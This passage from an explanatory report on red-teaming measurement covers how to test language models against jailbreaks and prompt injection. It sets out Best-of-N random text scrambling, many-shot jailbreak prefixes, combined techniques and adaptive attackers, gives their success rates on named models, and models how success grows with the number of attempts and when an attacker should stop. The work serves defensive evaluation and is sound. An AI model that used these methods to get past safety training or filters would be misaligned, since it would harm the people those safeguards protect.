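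The larger groups in the taxonomy make the full array longer. Each of the 23 core strategies has to be tested with each of the 18 transform choices, so covering every pair takes at least 23 × 18 = 414 tests. If all the components are compatible, 414 are also enough, because the add-ons and follow-ups fit into the same tests. Covering every combination of three components takes at least 2,898. A random sample of 1,000 variants would miss about 8% of the pairings between strategies and transforms, assuming the variants are spread evenly over the core strategies and every transform choice is equally likely.

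Covering arrays are useful in software because most failures involve only a few factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, an overview from the US standards agency NIST, describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that no failure involving more than six factors has yet been found. If every failure involves at most t factors, then covering all combinations of t factors is, in NIST's words, "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing".

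If jailbreaks behaved the same way, a few hundred or a few thousand tests could replace billions. This would work only if every successful attack depended on just a few components, and those components succeeded every time, whatever else the input contained.

### Do failures depend on few components?

A few components of a combined transformation explain most of its effect on average performance. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung et al., 2026) tested five image and text models under one or two kinds of distortion at a time, then trained a separate model to predict the results for three or four. With three distortions at six levels each, 91 measured combinations were enough to predict the other 125. The error in average accuracy was generally below 7%, but it reached 11 percentage points in one region where all three distortions were strong.

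An attacker needs only a variant that works, so they don't care about the average success rate. An estimate of that rate with an error of several percentage points cannot distinguish a large pool with no working variants from one with hundreds of thousands.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) looked for rare failures of this kind. It tested four small models on 1,500 questions about images while distorting the image, the wording of the question, or both. The 20 image distortions and 20 wording distortions made 400 combinations. The distortions were ordinary noise, such as blur and typing errors, not attacks. For the two Qwen models, 26% and 29% of the questions that survived every distortion applied alone failed under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average would have looked excellent.

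They then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question.

| How the tester chose the 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found (two Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% and 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% and 68% |
| Combinations that had most often broken other models | 80% and 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice but still missed more than two-fifths of the vulnerable questions. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each of the two distortions as separate factors, and the failures tended to occur at particular settings of all four. An array that covers only pairs may not include those combinations. If they had combined each distortion's kind and strength into one factor, there would have been only two factors, but covering every pair would have taken all 400 tests. The number of factors involved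 in a failure therefore depends partly on how the tester divides up the input.

The success of the last method suggests that developers should keep records of what broke earlier models. *h4rm3l* found that the best attacks transfer poorly, but its search tailored each attack to one model, whereas blur and typing errors are the same for every model. Records of old attacks are therefore likely to help most against attackers who reuse common techniques.

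Jailbreaks are a more extreme case of failure in combination. In *Borrowed Strength* (2026), two methods that each worked on at most 4.7% of harmful behaviours worked on up to 67% when combined. Using them separately could have reached at most 9.4%. Testing techniques one at a time would have made both look nearly harmless, which is why Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test compositions. A pairwise array would at least have put the two methods in the same test.

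Putting two techniques in the same test may still not reveal the failure. In the eight-test array for 21 add-ons, the seven tests that include add-ons contain an average of 12 each, and a given pair may appear together only once. If one of the other ten interferes with the pair, or the input becomes too complicated for the model to follow, the test will pass even though the two work well together without the others. The interference that Bugnot and colleagues found among pairs makes this a serious possibility. One remedy is to add short variants with just two add-ons. There are 210 possible pairs, so trying each with every core strategy takes 4,830 tests.

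### Repeating each test

A conventional program usually fails in the same way each time it receives the same input, but a language model may not. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of the Qwen models, about 90% recurred. They ran the models at temperature zero, so results would probably have varied more at the settings chatbots normally use.

Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, agreed with the overall verdict from 20 samples 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

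Those numbers are enough to show what a model usually does, but an attacker needs only one success. By the formula for repeated attempts, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching a variant that works 10% of the time, and 299 runs for one that works 1% of the time.

At 299 runs per test, the 414-test array requires about 124,000 answers for each harmful request, or about 45 million for the 360 requests that Timm and colleagues used. Their automated grader, which wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers, would raise up to 2,800 false alarms per request, far too many for people to check. A developer therefore has to accept a lower chance of detecting rare successes, test fewer requests, or rerun flagged variants automatically before anyone reads the answers.

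Running the same 414 texts 299 times is also a poor use of the budget. If the tester changes the add-ons from run to run while keeping every pair covered, each pair is tested alongside many different components, so no single interfering component can mask its effect in every run. If each add-on has a one-half chance of appearing in each of 1,000 random variants, any two add-ons appear together about 250 times. Random variation therefore works well for testing add-ons, but a planned array is more useful for pairing core strategies with transforms, because a random sample leaves some of those pairs untested.

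These designs cover only the components on the list. Timm and colleagues took most of their components from public sources. When a new component appears, the number of extra tests it needs depends on its type. The eight-test array has room for 35 add-ons, so a new add-on needs no extra tests, but a new core strategy needs at least 18, one for each transform choice.

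## Measuring success against the number of attempts

Testing components shows which variants can work. A developer also needs to know how many harmful requests an attacker with a given budget can get answered. The direct way to measure this is to run the search and plot the attack success rate against N, the number of attempts.

### From a log of attempts to a curve

The measurement has five steps.

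1. Fix the set of harmful requests. Every later percentage is a share of this set.
2. Fix the distribution of transformations, meaning which ones the test can draw and how often, along with the model's temperature and any filters around it.
3. Set the largest N and a stopping rule. Stopping at the first success saves money, while continuing gives a better estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
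4. Grade every answer automatically, and have a person read each one that the grader flags. If a flag is wrong, resume the search on that request.
5. Resample the record to estimate the success rate at every smaller N.

Resampling is necessary because a single run gives only one order of attempts, and whether a working variant turns up on attempt 3 or attempt 300 is partly luck. In their Best-of-N study, Hughes and colleagues shuffled each request's failures and successes 100 times and averaged the results. Since they stopped at the first success, a request that broke on attempt n has one success among n attempts, and that success is equally likely to land in any position after shuffling. The request therefore counts as broken within N attempts with probability N/n, for N up to n. A request that broke on attempt 1,000 adds a tenth of a success to the curve at N = 100.

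This method treats a request that never broke as unbreakable, when its p may only be very small. A single success is also thin evidence about p. A tester who can afford to continue for a fixed number of attempts n, and who counts c successes among them, can use a better estimate:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N)

C(a, b) is again the number of ways to pick b things from a set of a. For example, 3 successes in 200 attempts give an estimated 14% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts.

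### The Best-of-N experiments

Hughes and colleagues released their study in December 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The crude text transformations scrambled letters inside words, capitalized letters at random and altered a few characters. Each attempt used a new random combination of these changes.

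The models in the table date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages are an outdated guide to current models. The study is still the fullest public account of how success grows with N.

| Model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Cost at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 |
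| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 |

Sending each request once, in plain wording, produced a harmful answer to one of 159 requests (0.6%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A test that stopped there would have missed almost all of the harmful answers that repeated attempts produced.

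The study's error bars reflect variation from the order of the attempts but not from the choice of requests, which matters more at large N. If the 159 requests are a random sample of the harmful requests people might send, the 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The costs include the grader, which accounted for 95% of the total on the cheapest models. An attacker who reads the answers in person would spend less money but more time. A technique that works across many requests costs more to find. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding one cost under $300 for two 2026 models, while for two others none was found for less than an estimated $14,000.

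The same approach worked on images and sound, with up to 7,200 attempts. The images showed the request as text in varying fonts, colours and positions, and success ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. For audio, the researchers varied the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of spoken requests and succeeded on 59% to 87% of them. Audio models had mostly withstood any one of these changes alone. Hughes and colleagues add in the conference version that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In an online comment, Hughes reported 69.2% success on the smaller o1-mini at 3,000 attempts.

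Two defended systems did better at first. Circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins a harmful answer, limited the attack's success rate to 52%, compared with 94% on a closely related model without them. Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan, limited it to 5% after 6,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and Cygnet's rate rose to 67%. A success curve therefore describes one attack on one system, and a low curve may only mean the tester chose a weak attack.

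Most of the Cygnet successes were also partial. About 90% of the answers the grader flagged contained the message Cygnet prints when it cuts an answer off. The researchers counted them because harmful information had appeared before the cutoff. A stricter standard would have given a much lower figure for the same log.

### Why random changes work

An attacker who sends an unchanged request 10,000 times would get some harmful answers by luck. To separate luck from the effect of the transformations, Hughes and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributed.

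The baseline was to send the plain request 500 times at temperature 1. Random transformations got harmful answers to 3.5 times as many requests as this baseline on two of the three leading text models, and 22 times as many on the third. For image requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 plain attempts produced no harmful answers.

Setting the temperature to zero while keeping the transformations lowered success at N = 10,000 by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. Repeatedly sending the untransformed prompt at temperature zero barely raised success, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack therefore works by varying the input alone, and the randomness in the model's word choice increases the attack's success rate further.

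No particular transformation seemed to explain the successes. The researchers gave models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts and asked them to describe each list, but the descriptions did not differ in any useful way. A study of the audio settings found no significant link between a request's content and the changes that made it succeed. This evidence is weak because both tests could miss a subtle pattern, but it is consistent with the finding that successful prompts worked again only about 20% of the time overall.

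The attack that Hughes and colleagues studied finds some inputs that are much better than average, though few of them are dependable. Their conclusion that it exploits randomness and does not discover reliable patterns therefore seems slightly too strong. In their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than three-quarters of the text requests that eventually succeeded took over 100 attempts. If all variants of such a request had the same chance of success, resending the one that worked would succeed about 1% of the time or less, but successful text prompts on that model worked again 15% of the time.

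Blocking one kind of scrambling is therefore unlikely to help a defender much. The attacker needs only some source of variation that leaves the request readable, and the study used one that had hardly been tuned.

### Adding a second technique

The attack needs far fewer attempts when each one starts with text designed to weaken refusals on many different requests. Hughes and colleagues placed the same opening text before each request and then transformed both at random. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the opening text was a many-shot jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. On its own, this text succeeded on 6.3% of the requests.

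With it, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. The paper's appendix gives 218, which matches the reported 28-fold reduction. It took 149 attempts on GPT-4o and 71 on Gemini 1.5 Flash to match the success rates that had previously taken 6,000. Success after 6,000 attempts also rose, from 74% to 89% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 58% to 94% on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

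These savings don't include the work of preparing the opening text. The researchers built the one for Claude from harmful answers that earlier Best-of-N runs had produced. The text also makes every attempt longer and so more expensive, but an attacker can prepare it once and reuse it for any number of requests.

### How grader errors accumulate

Even a grader far more accurate than the one Timm and colleagues used can make a success curve unreliable at large N. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and the model refuses a request every time, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. Without human checks, the measured success rate would approach 100% as attempts increase, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

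The errors occur mostly on the hardest requests. About 2% of first flags are false for a request with a p of 5%, compared with about 91% for a request with a p of 0.01%. Easy requests break early, so most of the errors are at the right-hand end of the curve, where a developer looks for the effect of a determined attacker.

Missed successes distort the measurement much less, as long as the grader misses them at random. In a repeated search, the MLCommons grader's miss rate of 16.4% would only make the attacker seem to need about 1.2 times as many attempts.

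Before reading the flagged answers, Hughes and colleagues used simple rules to discard common false positives, such as answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that merely restated the request. Their corrections by hand then understated the attack's success, because the search had already stopped on the falsely flagged requests, and these counted as unbroken after far fewer than 10,000 attempts. This is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N, which gives a false impression of a limit. Resuming the search after each false flag, as in step 4, avoids the problem.

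A panel of models can check flagged answers when there are too many for people to read. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and sent every flagged answer to five judge models from different companies. Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak if at least four judges rated it harmful. The panel rejected between 6% and 85% of the flagged answers, depending on the attack and the target. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

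Franco published the results at every threshold, for two kinds of attack that all three models faced.

| Judges who must agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 ranks best under every rule, so that finding is fairly reliable. Either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 ranks worst, depending on the rule, and the rate for Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold across rules. All of these rates could be too low, because the panel never reviewed harmful answers that the first grader had missed.

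Judges and people also have to read the whole answer. Franco found that, in a sample of answers that all five judges had called harmful, about a fifth began with a refusal or with cautious or educational language and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

### Jailbreak results for newer models

The same study shows that leading models have become more resistant to simple disguises. Franco tried six fixed re-encodings and templates on each request, making about 47,000 attempts per model. These disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco did not run this test on Fable 5.1. An adaptive attack, in which another model rewrites the prompt after seeing the target's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

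These rates count attempts differently. With the fixed disguises, the attacker had six tries per request, and each try counted as one attempt. The 80 successes on Opus 4.8 could therefore cover up to 1% of the requests, if each was for a different request. With the adaptive attack, an entire search counted as one attempt, including several prompts over as many as three rounds. The adaptive attack was still much stronger, but the raw percentages overstate the difference.

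Six fixed attempts per request cannot establish Franco's conclusion that disguise alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the plain requests when Hughes and colleagues sent each one once, but it answered half of them when they tried up to 10,000 random variants of each. A comparable test of the 2026 models would need thousands of varied attempts per request.

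The study also concludes that extra rounds help an attacker little, since just over half of the adaptive successes on the two Fable models came in the first round. But yields always fall when a test mixes easy and hard requests, because attacks on the easy ones succeed first. On the 2024 models, each additional attempt also added fewer successes than the one before, yet the success rate was still rising after thousands of attempts.

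Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model than the other two did, which may have raised its rate. The tests did not include the filters and monitoring that a finished product may add, and these would lower all the rates.

### Repeated attempts at prompt injection

Some of the most detailed figures on repeated attempts against recent models are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker's goal differs from a jailbreaker's, but success over repeated attempts is calculated the same way.

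The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against the late-2025 model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. VentureBeat reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200, but additional safeguards reduced the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

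One test in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's safety testing, used a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. On Opus 5, the attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the Claude models ran without additional safeguards and the others may have had some.

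The second kind uses an adaptive attacker that makes 200 attempts in each test scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding, and 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. In computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in 1 of the 14 scenarios.

The formula for repeated attempts would have predicted nearly the same outcome for both.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
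|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 33% | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7% | 66% |

Every prediction is too high, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens as N grows, because the formula ignores how successes are distributed across scenarios. The two Opus 5 rows at the bottom show how much that distribution can differ. In computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios.

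A safeguard can improve one measure while the other gets worse. Adding a check for injected instructions to Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, reduced the success rate of coding attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences this small may be chance. The small number of scenarios also makes the estimates imprecise. One break in 14, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 34%.

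### What a single-attempt rate can and cannot show

Most published figures give a single rate. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the rate alone doesn't show how many requests would get through after repeated attempts.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Its results for three models released in November 2026 are:

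| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra is an average over many tests, and for random attempts the formula gives too high a figure whenever p differs between requests. If p were 2.9% for every request, 100 random attempts would break 95% of the requests. If 2.9% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, 100 attempts would break only 2.9%, the same as one attempt. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.9% to 95%, and the average alone is not enough to determine it.

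A skilled attacker might exceed the upper figure, because the average also mixes strong attacks with weak ones. Suppose one attack in 50 works on every request and the other 49 never work. The average success rate is 2%, and the formula gives a 64% chance of success in 50 attempts. But an attacker who tries each attack once is certain to succeed by the fiftieth attempt, and one who already knows which attack works needs only one.

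Attackers also differ widely in how often they succeed. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% on the most resistant model to 11.4% on the least resistant. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet about three-quarters of them never broke a model. Some of them may have sent only a few messages, but the 1,179 who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each.

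The formula works if a developer records successes separately for each request, applies the formula to each request's own p, and then averages the results. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the scenario that broke had a p of about 7.5%, which makes success within 200 attempts nearly certain. The other 13 scenarios contribute zero, so the average is 1 in 14, which matches the measured result. But 200 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a p of up to 1.5%, so an attacker with 2,000 attempts might break several of the scenarios that survived.

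## Forecasting success at budgets that were not tested

A developer who can test only 1,000 attempts per request may face an attacker who can make 100,000. To forecast that attacker's success, the developer has to extend the measured curve beyond 1,000 attempts. The forecast depends mostly on the requests that were hardest to break in the test, and the developer has the least data on those.

### Why the average falls slowly

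If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. When p is 1%, every 229 additional attempts divide that chance by ten. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern for individual requests in the Best-of-N data. But the failure rate, the share of all requests still unanswered after N attempts, fell far more slowly on most models.

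Averaging over requests explains the difference. If E stands for that average, then

ASR(N) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

Easy requests soon stop contributing to the failure rate, so nearly all failures at large N come from requests with a very small p.

To calculate the average, one needs a description of how p varies. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more requests close to p = 0. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N, so the average has an exact formula:

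E[(1 − p)^N] = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. For large N, the expression is close to a constant times N^(−α). This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in N divides the failure rate by 10^α.

With α = 1 and β = 99, the mean p is 1% and the failure rate is simply 99/(99 + N).

| Attempts per request | ASR if every p is 1% | ASR if p follows Beta(1, 99) |
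|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 91% |
| 10,000 | Almost exactly 100% | 99% |

Both sets of requests have the same single-attempt success rate. In the second, reaching 99.9% would take about 99,000 attempts per request.

### When an uncertain attacker should stop

An attacker who is unsure of p should lower their estimate of it after each failure. Suppose the attacker knows only that p follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. By Bayes' rule, after n failures on a request, the distribution of p for that request becomes Beta(1, 99 + n), and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(100 + n). That chance falls from 1% at the start to 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.1% after 900.

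If a success is worth $1,000 and each attempt costs $1, another attempt after n failures is worth making as long as 1,000/(100 + n) is greater than 1. The attacker should stop after about 900 failures, because each further failure lowers the odds of success. By that point the attacker has succeeded on 90% of requests, at an average cost of about $229 per request, including the requests that never succeeded.

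For any Beta distribution, with v the value of a success and c the cost of an attempt, the stopping point is

n = αv/c − α − β

An attacker who values a success at $10,000 would continue through 9,900 failures and give up on only 1% of requests. If the defender changed the distribution to Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%, an attacker who values a success at $1,000 would have no reason to start, but one who values it at $10,000 would still have a reason to.

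### Which distributions give a power law

The exponent of the power law depends only on how p is distributed near zero, so the distribution does not have to be exactly Beta. After N attempts, the unanswered requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the failure rate is therefore roughly proportional to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1).

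The proof also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to that model succeeded within the budget. There was therefore no group of requests with p close to zero to slow the rise in the average.

For the models that did follow a power law on text, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Extending the fitted curves to 90% success gives about 1,300 attempts for GPT-4o mini and about 9 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first figure is within the range the study measured, but the second is almost 900 times the largest budget tested, and a small change in the shape of the curve would alter it greatly.

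The exponent also depends on which requests are tested. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include requests that range in difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern. A developer who wants to forecast attacks in a particular domain therefore needs to test requests from that domain.

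### Forecasting from a short test

The simplest method is to fit a curve to the measured success rates and extend it. Hughes and colleagues used

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

which becomes a straight line when both sides are plotted on logarithmic scales. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is nearly the same power law as before. They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast success at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average, with 4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. They were accurate for the models that proved hardest to break, but consistently too low for those with high final success rates.

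In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit the distribution of p instead of the curve. Their method, SABER, has three steps.

1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Find the Beta distribution most likely to have produced those counts, allowing for the luck in each count.
3. Take the measured success rate at n and extend it with the fitted α:

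1 − ASR(N) = [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

For example, if an attack succeeds on 75% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, increasing the attempts tenfold divides the 25% failure rate by 10^0.37, or about 2.3. The forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts is therefore about 89%.

The evaluation of SABER covered three attacks on two models with two graders, using 159 requests from HarmBench. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the formula for repeated attempts to each request's observed success rate gave an error of 12.04 points, because this method assigns zero probability of success to every request that had no successes in the first 100 attempts.

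The fitted distributions can also show when a short test ranks attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a trained model that writes additions to the prompt beat random text changes on a single attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The random changes had an α of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the trained model, so their failure rate fell faster as attempts increased.

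Feng's team also worked out how to divide a fixed testing budget. In a simulated example with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Many test sets are much smaller. A tester with only 159 requests has to use all of them and put the rest of the budget into more attempts on each.

Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar estimator based on the distribution of p. On artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve. On real jailbreak data the true exponent is unknown, so they could only check that the two methods roughly agreed when given all the data.

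SABER has better support for forecasting success at ten times the tested budget, but its track record is short. The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and grader. Feng and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, and when their forecasts were still wrong, they were more often too low than too high. A developer would prefer forecasts that err high, because an underestimate makes a system look safer than it is.

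### Does the curve stay a power law?

Two papers from 2026 argue that a fixed exponent is not the whole story, and they disagree about what replaces it.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests to which an automated method had added text designed to weaken refusals. Their tests covered several small open models, and another language model graded the answers. For plain requests the failure rate followed a power law. With the added text it fell faster on weaker models, in line with

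failure rate ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The last factor is exponential. They call the change from one pattern to the other a polynomial–exponential crossover.

They explain this by a minimum value of p. A power law can continue indefinitely only if some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero. If a strong attack gives every request a p of at least p_min, the failure rate can never exceed (1 − p_min)^N, and μ is approximately p_min. With a minimum of 0.1%, the exponential factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and less than 0.0001 at 10,000, so a test of 100 attempts would show little sign of the exponential decay. Halder and colleagues found that a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack, which they attribute to the attack being weak relative to the model's safety training.

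*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no true power law. In its model, each request has a barrier E, with p = e^(−E), and the barriers are normally distributed across requests. This makes p log-normal, so fewer requests have p extremely close to zero than any power law requires. The exponent then rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of N. The full model has five parameters because it also describes how p varies between variants of one request and with the temperature.

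The main tests used two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 400 harmful requests. Biroli applied random noise to each request 100 times, collected 300 answers to each noisy version, and used those answers to forecast results for 10,000 new versions with one answer each. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's forecast of the failure rate was wrong, based on the more accurate of two graders.

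| Distribution or curve | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier model | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Beta distribution | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Power-law fit to the curve | 2.62 | 1.61 |

This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but forecasting this way does not yet reduce the number of answers needed. The short test used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the attack it predicted. Biroli used only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current commercial systems and had no filters around them.

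On Qwen 7B, with the same grader, the local exponent (the slope of the curve at a given number of attempts, N) rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. A fixed power law would give the same exponent at every N. Halder's formula would give ν + μN, which rises linearly with N, so the increase between 1,000 and 3,000 attempts would be about 29 times the increase between 30 and 100. The measured increases were nearly equal, at 0.12 and 0.11, as expected if the exponent rises with the logarithm of N.

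A rising exponent would also explain why power-law forecasts tend to be too low when success is high. Hughes and colleagues noticed a slight downward bend in the curve for GPT-4o, which suggested faster progress than a power law. But they used only 159 requests, and a small set can produce such a bend by itself.

Biroli uses this effect to explain the reported crossover. Any finite set contains a hardest request. Once almost all the others have succeeded, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining failure rate, which then falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the decline became exponential earlier in smaller subsets. The crossover in these data therefore resulted from the size of the set.

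This does not prove that Halder's crossover has the same cause. Biroli tested random noise, but Halder and colleagues report the crossover under deliberately written attack text, which could create a real floor. Biroli also says the barrier model doesn't cover attacks that improve a prompt over many steps, including the kind used in Halder's experiments.

Grading errors are a third possible explanation, because false flags on every request would also keep the measured p from falling below some minimum. On Qwen 3B with the less accurate grader, the curve became exponential after roughly 100 attempts. Biroli checked a sample of answers by hand and found that, on the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers flagged only by that grader were harmful, so the measured p of those requests came almost entirely from grading mistakes.

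Repeating Halder's attack on the same model with sets of, say, 400 and 10,000 requests from the same source would show whether a floor or the finite size of the set explains the results. Both curves should become exponential at about the same N if the attack creates a floor, but the larger set should follow the slower curve for longer if set size is responsible. People would have to check the flagged answers to the hardest requests, because grading errors would also create a floor.

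The choice of model matters for this test. With the spread of barriers that Biroli fitted to Qwen 7B, enlarging the set from 400 to 10,000 requests would make the hardest request about five times harder, which should be easy to detect. On Qwen 3B, graded the same way, it would be only about 1.6 times harder. Testers could save attempts by dropping each request once it had succeeded several times and using the rest of the budget on the others.

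For a defender, the spread of p across requests matters as much as its typical value. Suppose two models both have a median p of 1% with log-normal variation, but the standard deviation of log p is 0.5 for the first and 1.8 for the second. After ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on about 10% of requests to the first model and 21% to the second. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has still failed on about 0.2% of requests to the first and 9% to the second. The first model would look safer in a short test, although the second resists a long search better.

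### Forecasting the most effective prompt

An attacker pursuing one harmful goal may care less about the average prompt than about the best one in a large collection. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how effective that best prompt will be. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then extrapolate the upper tail of the distribution of these probabilities.

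1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of a sample of prompts, perhaps 1,000, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each probability q to a score, −log(−log q).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer prompt, such as the best one in 100,000.

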